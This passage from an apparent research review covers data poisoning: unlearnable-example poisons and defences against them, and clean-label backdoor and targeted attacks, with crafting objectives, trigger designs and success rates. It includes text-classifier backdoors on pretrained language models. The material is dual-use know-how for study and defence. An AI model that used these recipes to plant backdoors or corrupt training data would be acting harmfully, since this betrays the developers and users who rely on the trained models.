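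A trainer with clean test images can pick the best setting in each row. For ENTF, the best setting is normal training, which reaches 91.96%. For the mutual-information method, the best setting reaches only 70.56%, by far the lowest best result in the table. This is consistent with Tao and colleagues' bound, because the upper bound on the clean loss stays high if a poison makes the worst-case loss hard to lower. Accuracy for this method was still rising steeply between 6/255 and 8/255, so a larger budget might recover more.

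### The Bayes-error construction

Most of these methods alter the whole training set. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, designed theirs for a mixture of clean and poisoned data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution:

the average over x of [1 − max over classes c of p(c | x)].

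If 80% of the inputs that look a certain way are cats and 20% are dogs, the best possible answer is "cat", which is wrong 20% of the time. The Bayes error is higher when the classes overlap more.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the class probabilities for an image by taking a weighted vote among the labels of the other images. Labels count more when their images are closer in the features of a ResNet-18. They then perturb the images with projected gradient steps to raise the estimated error, limiting each perturbation to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the estimated error rose from 0.057 to 0.245.

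A network trained on only the altered images reached 28.12% accuracy, much higher than with the best availability poisons. The method compared better with other poisons when half of the training set was clean. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the altered half lowered this to 69.68%. When the other half was altered with error-minimising noise instead, adding it raised accuracy to 92.51%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the poisons of Fowl and colleagues, which had almost no effect when half of the training set was clean.

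The word "provably" applies to the estimated Bayes error, which the procedure cannot lower if its steps are small enough, even if some images have to stay clean. The theorem doesn't establish how much the estimate will rise, and it doesn't bound a trained network's accuracy on clean test images. A Bayes error of 0.245 would allow about 75% accuracy on the altered distribution, so it can't by itself explain the 28.12%.

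If a trainer found and removed the altered images, the model's accuracy would return to 91.16%. This would defeat a poisoner who wanted to damage the model, but it would suit someone who wanted their photographs left out of the training data.

Adversarial training raised accuracy on the fully altered set to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 21.5% lower than the accuracy from training on the original images, but they appear to be comparing it with normal training. If adversarial training on clean data gives about 85%, as Zhu and colleagues found, the perturbations account for only about half of the gap.

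### Compression and purification

A trainer can also try to remove the perturbations before training. JPEG compression discards much of an image's fine detail, including some of the perturbation. Purification rebuilds each image with a generative model. AVATAR does this with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. D-VAE separates the perturbation from the picture with an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and then decodes it.

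Zhu and colleagues tested these defences on several poisons, but not on those of Fowl and colleagues. The compression method in the table is called image shortcut squeezing.

| Defence | Clean data | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise | Mutual-information method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 82.71% | 82.78% | 82.59% | 81.35% |
| Diffusion model | 89.15% | 86.62% | 86.28% | 86.18% |
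| Autoencoder | 93.29% | 91.42% | 86.38% | 84.86% |

After compression, models trained on any of the three kinds of poisoned data were nearly as accurate as models trained on compressed clean data. Their accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than with normal training on clean images, but compression itself caused almost all of that loss. Diffusion purification reduces accuracy less. With it, training on data poisoned by the mutual-information method gave 86.18% accuracy, compared with 70.56% under the best adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly against the strongest defences.

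### Starting from a pretrained network

Many people who train image models start from a network that already recognises ordinary images and fine-tune it on their own data. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this approach weakens many poisons without any special defence. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, updating all its weights, and compared it with one trained from random weights. On clean CIFAR-10 data, the fine-tuned network reached 84.10% accuracy.

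| Poison | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.18% | 74.46% |
| Synthetic patches | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Game-theoretic method | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT, proposed by Li and colleagues | 10.18% | 14.40% |

A pretrained network can already connect the visible content with the labels, so it relies less on the added patterns. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, and accuracy on poisoned data fell steadily.

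Fine-tuning often leaves some layers frozen at their pretrained values, and Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested how the choice of frozen layers affects training on poisoned data. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights on images poisoned with autoregressive noise reached 13.91% accuracy. Freezing the first two of its four blocks at pretrained values raised accuracy to 79.27%, while freezing the last two gave 12.41%. With the first two blocks frozen, their features for clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98. Those blocks respond mostly to the coarse patterns of natural images, and the perturbations have relatively more energy in finer patterns, so little of the perturbation reaches the layers that are still learning.

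Both groups propose new poisons. BAIT, from Li and colleagues, uses one perturbation per class and trains it to outweigh the image in determining the network's output. For example, the poisoner first updates a pretrained network on correctly labelled images of dogs with the dog perturbation and cats with the cat perturbation. The poisoner then adds the cat perturbation to a dog image and adjusts the perturbation until the network outputs "cat". At first, the wrong class is one that the network easily confuses with the right one. Later, it is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

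The 14.40% accuracy comes from a test in which the poisoner and the trainer had the same pretrained network. When the trainer's network had learned from CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet, accuracy was 20.58%, still well below the results for the earlier poisons. BAIT also withstood moderate JPEG compression. Accuracy was 27.48% at a quality of 20, but rose to 68.08% at a quality of 10, where clean data gave 73.95%. One possible weakness is that BAIT adds the same pattern to every image in a class, which a trainer could look for. The augmentation and compression tests don't cover this.

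Wang and colleagues instead constrain the perturbation so that its effect on early layers resembles that of natural image content. A model pretrained on ImageNet and trained on this poison with its early layers frozen reached 32.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.88% for the strongest earlier poison they tested. A trainer can weaken this protection too, by choosing pretraining that makes the early layers respond more strongly to visible content. This raised accuracy to 55.29% in the most extreme version tested.

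Neither group tested the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues. Those perturbations imitate features that a clean network uses to recognise another class, so a pretrained network might respond to them more strongly than to an arbitrary pattern. Or it might recognise the visible content well enough that the perturbations have little effect.

### Searching for damaging augmentations

Adversarial training uses the small pixel changes that raise the loss most. UEraser, a defence from 2023, applies the same principle to larger changes, such as swapping colour channels or distorting the image. It generates several altered versions of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. A change that raises the loss has probably disrupted the pattern the network was using.

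In October 2026, Dang, Sura and Xiong tried to improve on this in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*. Their method first trains a network on the poisoned data, so that it learns the added pattern. To raise that network's loss, it then uses gradients to choose among up to 18 operations, including colour adjustments, blurring and geometric changes such as rotation. A penalty discourages changes that would destroy the visible object.

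With the method, a ResNet-18 trained on data poisoned with error-minimising noise reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 77.29% for random choices from the same operations and 83.88% for UEraser. UEraser also did better on the other five poisons, with accuracies between 88% and 91%. The new method had learned its operations from error-minimising noise, and they transferred badly to some other poisons. On autoregressive noise it reached only 22.10%, compared with 48.01% for random choices. When Dang and colleagues ran the search directly on one of the other poisons, the method's accuracy on that poison rose from 54.95% to 85.88%, still below UEraser's 90.21%.

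With UEraser, a network trained on the adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues reached 88.39% accuracy, compared with 91.93% for one trained on clean data with the same defence. The corresponding figures for the new method and for random choices are 80.0% and 77.29%. These are identical to the figures for error-minimising noise, which may be a copying error. UEraser was less effective against some other poisons in tests by Zhu and colleagues, where accuracy was 67.14% for the mutual-information method and 69.63% for robust error-minimising noise. Diffusion purification raised both above 86%.

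### Released data can't be updated

The poisoner must choose a perturbation before publishing an image and can't change it in copies that other people have already downloaded. A trainer can keep those copies and try each new defence as it appears. For example, a defence published two years after the adversarial poisons of 2021 recovered 88.39% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues accept that their own method may be at the same disadvantage.

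Researchers therefore learn little about how long a poison will last by testing it against the defences of its own time. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of ways to protect images, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that most protections are still tested against opponents who adapt little or not at all. They also find little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks.

Temporary protection can still be worth having. To overcome it, the trainer has to suspect that the data is poisoned, obtain clean images for testing, and accept the extra computation and lower accuracy that come with the defence. A trainer with millions of other images may prefer to discard the altered ones. But faces change slowly, so a photograph published today could still help a recognition system identify the person years later, when better defences against poisoning are available.

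## How are correctly labelled images altered to plant a backdoor or change one prediction?

Poisons that lower a model's overall accuracy are easy to notice by testing the model on clean images. A backdoor is harder to notice because it acts only on images that contain the trigger, so accuracy on clean images is almost unchanged. Its success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class after the attacker adds the trigger.

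In 2017, Gu and colleagues planted backdoors by adding a small pattern to randomly chosen images and changing their labels to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced this attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with only 75 of 50,000 images poisoned. However, the wrong labels can expose the poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images by loss. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 with the highest loss, where a person inspecting them would see, for example, a lorry labelled "bird".

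### Why the image competes with the trigger

The poisoner could avoid wrong labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, but this hardly worked when Turner and colleagues tried it. Even when they poisoned 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

A network can classify a photograph of a bird as "bird" from the bird alone, so it learns little about a trigger added to the picture. With cross-entropy loss, if the network gives the labelled class a probability p, the size of the gradient on that class's logit is proportional to 1 − p. For an easy bird photograph with p = 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01, and this small gradient is spread across the trigger and everything else in the picture. For an image with p = 0.10, 1 − p is 0.90, so the gradient is 90 times as large. The lorry mislabelled as "bird"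 starts with a low p, so training strengthens the link between the trigger and "bird".

### Making the image harder to classify

Turner and colleagues therefore lower p without changing the label:

1. Take some images of the target class.
2. Run PGD against a separate, adversarially trained network to raise the loss for the correct class. They used 100 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 300 on the 0–255 scale, or about 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.
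3. Add the trigger, a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner.
4. Keep the original label.

The perturbation makes the bird harder to recognise, while the trigger is the same in every poisoned image, so the network can lower its loss by relying on the trigger. At test time, the attacker adds only the trigger to the image.

When Turner and colleagues poisoned 75 images, or 1.5% of the target class, the attack's success rate was above 50% for half of the classes. Without the perturbation, the attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images. Accuracy on clean images did not appear to change, except when they poisoned the whole target class. The network then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified clean images of that class.

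They also tracked the loss on 300 poisoned car images during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout, so the network relied heavily on the trigger to classify them.

Turner and colleagues also tried using an image generator to blend each image slightly towards another class, but this attack had lower success rates than the one using adversarial perturbations. They suggest that the blended images lack clear features, so the network can classify them with only a weak link to the trigger. At test time, the trigger has to override clear features of another class, and adversarial perturbations train the network for this by adding evidence for another class to the poisoned images. This explanation fits a test with random noise, in which adding a little noise to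 the poisoned images made the attack stronger but adding a lot made it weaker.

Fowl and colleagues found that adversarially trained crafting models produce very weak availability poisons. Such a model works well here, perhaps because this perturbation only has to make the visible content less useful and doesn't have to make the victim model learn a pattern that also occurs in clean images.

Ordinary data augmentation stopped the basic attack, because random crops and flips moved or removed the corner pattern. Turner and colleagues made the attack work again by putting the pattern in all four corners. They also made the trigger fainter, changing each pixel by 16 levels, which raised the number of images needed to about 300. The attacker can still use the full-strength pattern at test time. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength one almost always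 succeeded.

### Changing the prediction for one chosen image

Some attackers can't add a trigger at test time. For example, someone passing a supervised face-recognition camera may not be allowed to wear anything unusual. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) poison the training data so that the model misclassifies one particular unaltered image.

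Let t be the chosen image, such as a fish, and b a base image from the class that the attacker wants the model to output, such as a dog. The poisoner looks for the image x that minimises

‖h(x) − h(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²,

where h gives the features of an image, the values in the network's last layer before the class scores. The first term pulls the poison towards the fish in feature space. The second keeps it close to the dog in pixels, so that a person labels it "dog", and β sets the balance between the two.

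The search begins at the base image. Each iteration takes a gradient step that lowers the first term, then moves part of the way back toward the base image. If the step size times β is 0.25, for instance, the new image is a weighted average of the image after the gradient step (80%) and the base image (20%).

### Why retraining only the last layer helps the attacker

Many developers take a pretrained network, freeze its layers and train only a new last layer. The poison's features h(x) then stay as close to the fish's features h(t) as the poisoner made them. The last layer computes each class score as a sum of features weighted by w, so the poison's and the fish's scores for a class can differ by at most ‖w‖₂ · ‖h(x) − h(t)‖₂. If the features nearly coincide and the new layer confidently labels the poison "dog", it will usually label the fish "dog" too.

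Shafahi and colleagues tested this on an Inception network retrained to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They ran the attack once for each of the 1,099 test images, adding a single poisoned image each time, and it always succeeded. Accuracy on the other images fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. Limiting the perturbation to two levels out of 255 gave the same success rate.

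The test was favourable to the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible when developers retrain a network this way.

Retraining all the layers of a small pretrained CIFAR-10 network stopped a single poison image from working. The early layers changed so that the poison's features were again close to those of its own class, while the features of the image the attacker wanted misclassified stayed where they were. The attack had exploited a flaw in the original features, which training on the correctly labelled poison corrected.

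To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues made 50 poisons from different base images, first blending the chosen image into each base at 30% opacity. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the chosen image was a bird and the bases were dogs. Removing any one of the optimisation, the variety of bases or the blending made it fail. The blending is much less subtle than the perturbations in the dog and fish test. For example, if a pixel has a value of 200 in the base and 50 in the chosen image, blending lowers it to 155.

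The 2020 survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a backdoor that uses the same idea. The poisoner alters target-class images to bring their features closer to those of images that carry the trigger, so the trigger itself never appears in the training data.

### Matching the gradient instead of the features

A network trained from random weights has no fixed features for the poisoner to aim at. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, aim at the weight updates instead. If the poisoner could add the chosen image to the training data with the wrong label, each update would move the weights against the gradient

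a = ∇_θ L(θ, t, wrong label).

The poisoner can't do that, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient q points the same way. The attack minimises

1 − (a · q)/(‖a‖₂‖q‖₂),

which is zero when the two gradients have the same direction.

Suppose a network has two weights. Let a = (3, 4) be the gradient of the loss on the target image t with the wrong label, and let q = (4, 3) be the gradient of the training loss on the poisons. Their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A training step of −0.01q changes the wrong-label loss by about −0.01 × 24 = −0.24, so training on the poisons also trains the network to give t the wrong label. When Geiping and colleagues trained on clean data alone, the cosine similarity was negative, and training pushed the network away from the wrong label.

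The poisoner computes both gradients on one pretrained network with fixed weights, so the attack aligns them only for those weights. Geiping and colleagues prove that training will keep lowering the loss for the wrong label if the gradients stay aligned throughout and the steps are small enough. They also measured the alignment during a victim's training, and it stayed positive, which supports the assumption that the gradients stay aligned but doesn't prove it.

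The attack starts from eight random initial perturbations, runs 250 steps from each, and keeps the set of poisons with the best alignment. Restarts take little compute because the poisoner can compare the results without training a victim model on each. More restarts improved the success rate.

Augmentation also affected the attack's success rate, which was 32.5% when the victim augmented its images and the poisoner ignored this, and 91.25% when the poisoner applied random crops and flips during the search.

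The table compares objectives for networks trained from random weights on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned. *MetaPoison*, a 2020 attack, simulates a few steps of the victim's training instead of matching gradients.

| Objective | Six-layer network, 32/255 | ResNet-18, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |

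These averages are over ten chosen images, with eight victim models trained for each. The Poison Frogs row shows results for that attack's objective within Geiping and colleagues' framework, without the blending that Shafahi and colleagues needed.

On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 when only 0.05% of the images were altered and no pixel value changed by more than 8 out of 255. It also worked on other common ImageNet networks, such as ResNet-50. But poisons made on one architecture can be much weaker against another. In a CIFAR-10 benchmark with the same limit on pixel changes, poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that architecture and 8% against VGG11. Making the poisons with six models of three types raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%. Turner and colleagues' backdoor succeeded at most 2% of the time in the same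 benchmark, so its earlier results do not hold in every setting.

### Which images should the poisoner alter?

If a backdoor needs images that are hard to classify, the poisoner can choose ones that already are. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) ranks the target class's images by the size of the prediction error during training and adds the trigger to the hardest, which gave a higher success rate than adding it to random ones. Other researchers have ranked images by loss, by gradient size, or by how often the network forgets them during training, according to *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025).

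In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) tested the idea on film reviews and hate-speech detection. They trained a substitute model, then added a trigger to the target-class texts whose correct labels it gave the lowest probabilities. Triggers included a fixed sentence, a rare word such as "cf", a Biblical style and an unusual sentence structure. They poisoned 2% of the training texts and tried 48 combinations of model, dataset and trigger.

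| Texts chosen for poisoning | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 42.2% |
| Lowest probability for the correct label | 67.7% |
| Just above 50% | 55.2% |
| Just below 50% | 53.1% |

The average somewhat overstates the benefit. In six of the 48 combinations, random selection had a success rate of zero, and the model's accuracy on clean texts was suspiciously low (exactly 86.0% in five cases and 49.9% on a two-class task in the sixth). Those models had probably learned to give every text the same label. Without these six combinations, the average success rate is 48.2% for random selection and 67.7% for the hardest texts, a gain of about 20 percentage points instead of 25.

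The gain also depended on the victim model. The average rose from 19% to 61% with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, but only from 58% to 61% with a small network trained from scratch. The substitute was another pretrained language model, so the texts selected with it may not have been hard for the small network. In some combinations, choosing the hardest texts made the attack slightly weaker than choosing at random.

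*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 94% when the attack starts from the target-class images about which the model is most uncertain. The attack is on active learning, in which the model selects which images people should label next. Uncertain images are therefore more likely to enter the training set, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of a harder base image.

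*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) reports that the choice of input also matters for malware detectors. In its attack, the poisoner adds the trigger to harmless programs, which keep the label "benign", so that the detector classifies malware with the same trigger as benign.

### Is an adversarial perturbation needed at all?

The attack can work without the perturbation. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed pattern to randomly chosen images of the target class. The pattern alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by α, like a chessboard. With α at 10/255, poisoning 20 CIFAR-10 images gave a success rate of 95.72%. Clean accuracy was 94.55%, about the same as without poisoning. On a network trained on clean images, the same pattern produced the target class at most 5.2% of the time.

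They derive the pattern by asking which change stands out most from the natural variation between photographs. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a distinctive pattern should make them differ. If gᵢ is the change to pixel i, between −1 and 1, they maximise

λ × (the sum of (gᵢ − gⱼ)² over neighbouring pixels) + β × (the sum of gᵢ² over all pixels),

with λ and β both positive. Each squared difference is at most 4, when one neighbour is 1 and the other −1, and each gᵢ² is at most 1. The chessboard reaches both limits everywhere, and only its inverse does the same. The poisoner needs no crafting model and no images to work this out.

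The formula describes how distinctive a pattern is, but not how easily a network learns it, so Yang and colleagues tested several patterns with the same 20 images and the same α.

| Pattern | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Random black and white pixels | 4.15% |
| Chessboard of 2-by-2-pixel squares | 33.93% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Computed from the training images, brightness only | 93.48% |
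| Single-pixel chessboard | 95.72% |

On a square image, horizontal and vertical stripes are equally distinctive by this measure, but their success rates differ by more than 25 percentage points.

With the same budget and number of images, Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded 0.57% of the time, and *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which was designed to need only examples of the target class, succeeded 0.53% of the time. The comparison used only 20 faintly altered images, so it doesn't show that these earlier attacks fail in the settings they were designed for. Turner and colleagues designed theirs for 75 to 300 images and often a much more visible trigger.

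*Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) adapted two existing backdoors, whose triggers vary from image to image, by poisoning only target-class images. Both were ineffective even with 80% of the class poisoned. A fixed pattern isn't enough by itself, either. *Silent Killer* (2023) found that a single adversarial perturbation, shared by all the poisoned images, had limited success as a trigger when the labels stayed correct.

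Even one image poisoned with the chessboard pattern gave a success rate of 74.41%, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a network ignores a trigger whenever the image explains its label. The network might learn the pattern early, before it can recognise the objects, when p is low for every image. But Yang and colleagues found that early in training, the loss on poisoned images was similar to or higher than the loss on clean ones, so the network doesn't seem to learn the poisoned images unusually fast.

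The 20-image result also depends on the dataset and the network. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the attack reached 83.76% with 520 poisoned images and a budget of 16/255. Those images made up 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. Against a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the attack reached only 35.77% with 20 poisoned images and 53.58% with 100.

### How well do defences work?

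*HalluProbe* (2026) notes that filters that look for wrong labels are less effective against these attacks. A perturbed image of a bird may still have an unusually high loss under a separate clean model, but a person who checks it will see a bird and keep it. Discarding every high-loss image without checking would also remove difficult clean images, which are useful for training.

Some defences remove the backdoor during training. *HaS-Nets* (2020) tested one against the image-generator version of Turner and colleagues' attack, with 25% of the target class poisoned. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 61% to 11% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

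Poisons made by gradient matching are difficult to filter out. Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons' features were distributed like those of clean images, so filters did little better than guessing. Differentially private training helped, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), existing defences that repair a trained model could bring the success rate of *Narcissus* close to zero only by lowering the model's accuracy by 18 to 76 percentage points. The paper's own method trains a small add-on to the network that edits only the target class, and it could remove the backdoor if the defender knew that class. However, on three of the four CIFAR-10 architectures, both of the paper's tests for finding the target class picked the wrong one.

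The table gives CIFAR-10 results for several defences that Yang and colleagues tried against the chessboard pattern. The notch filter estimates how much of the pattern each image contains and subtracts it, so the defender has to know the pattern.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 95.72% |
| Removing and unlearning images with unusually low early loss | 91.37% | 97.63% |
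| Fine-tuning on clean images, with a penalty on large-norm neurons | 94.54% | 94.81% |
| Notch filter | 94.72% | 50.04% |
| Notch filter, trigger doubled at test time | 94.72% | 89.19% |

PoisonSpot, a detector built for clean-label backdoors, flagged 5% of the poisoned images and 73.84% of the clean ones.

Blurring worked much better. Each pixel in the pattern has neighbours with the opposite sign, so averaging neighbouring pixels cancels most of the pattern. A 3 by 3 pixel Gaussian blur with a width of 1 leaves about 1% of the pattern's strength, and the success rate fell to nearly zero. A blur with a width of 0.5 leaves about a third, and the success rate stayed at 95.97%.

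Yang and colleagues then adapted the attack, using squares of 2 by 2 pixels and poisoning 100 images instead of 20. Under the stronger blurs, it succeeded 51% to 71% of the time, which rose to at least 98% when they doubled the trigger at test time. As with availability poisons, though, the poisoner has to anticipate the defence before releasing the images.
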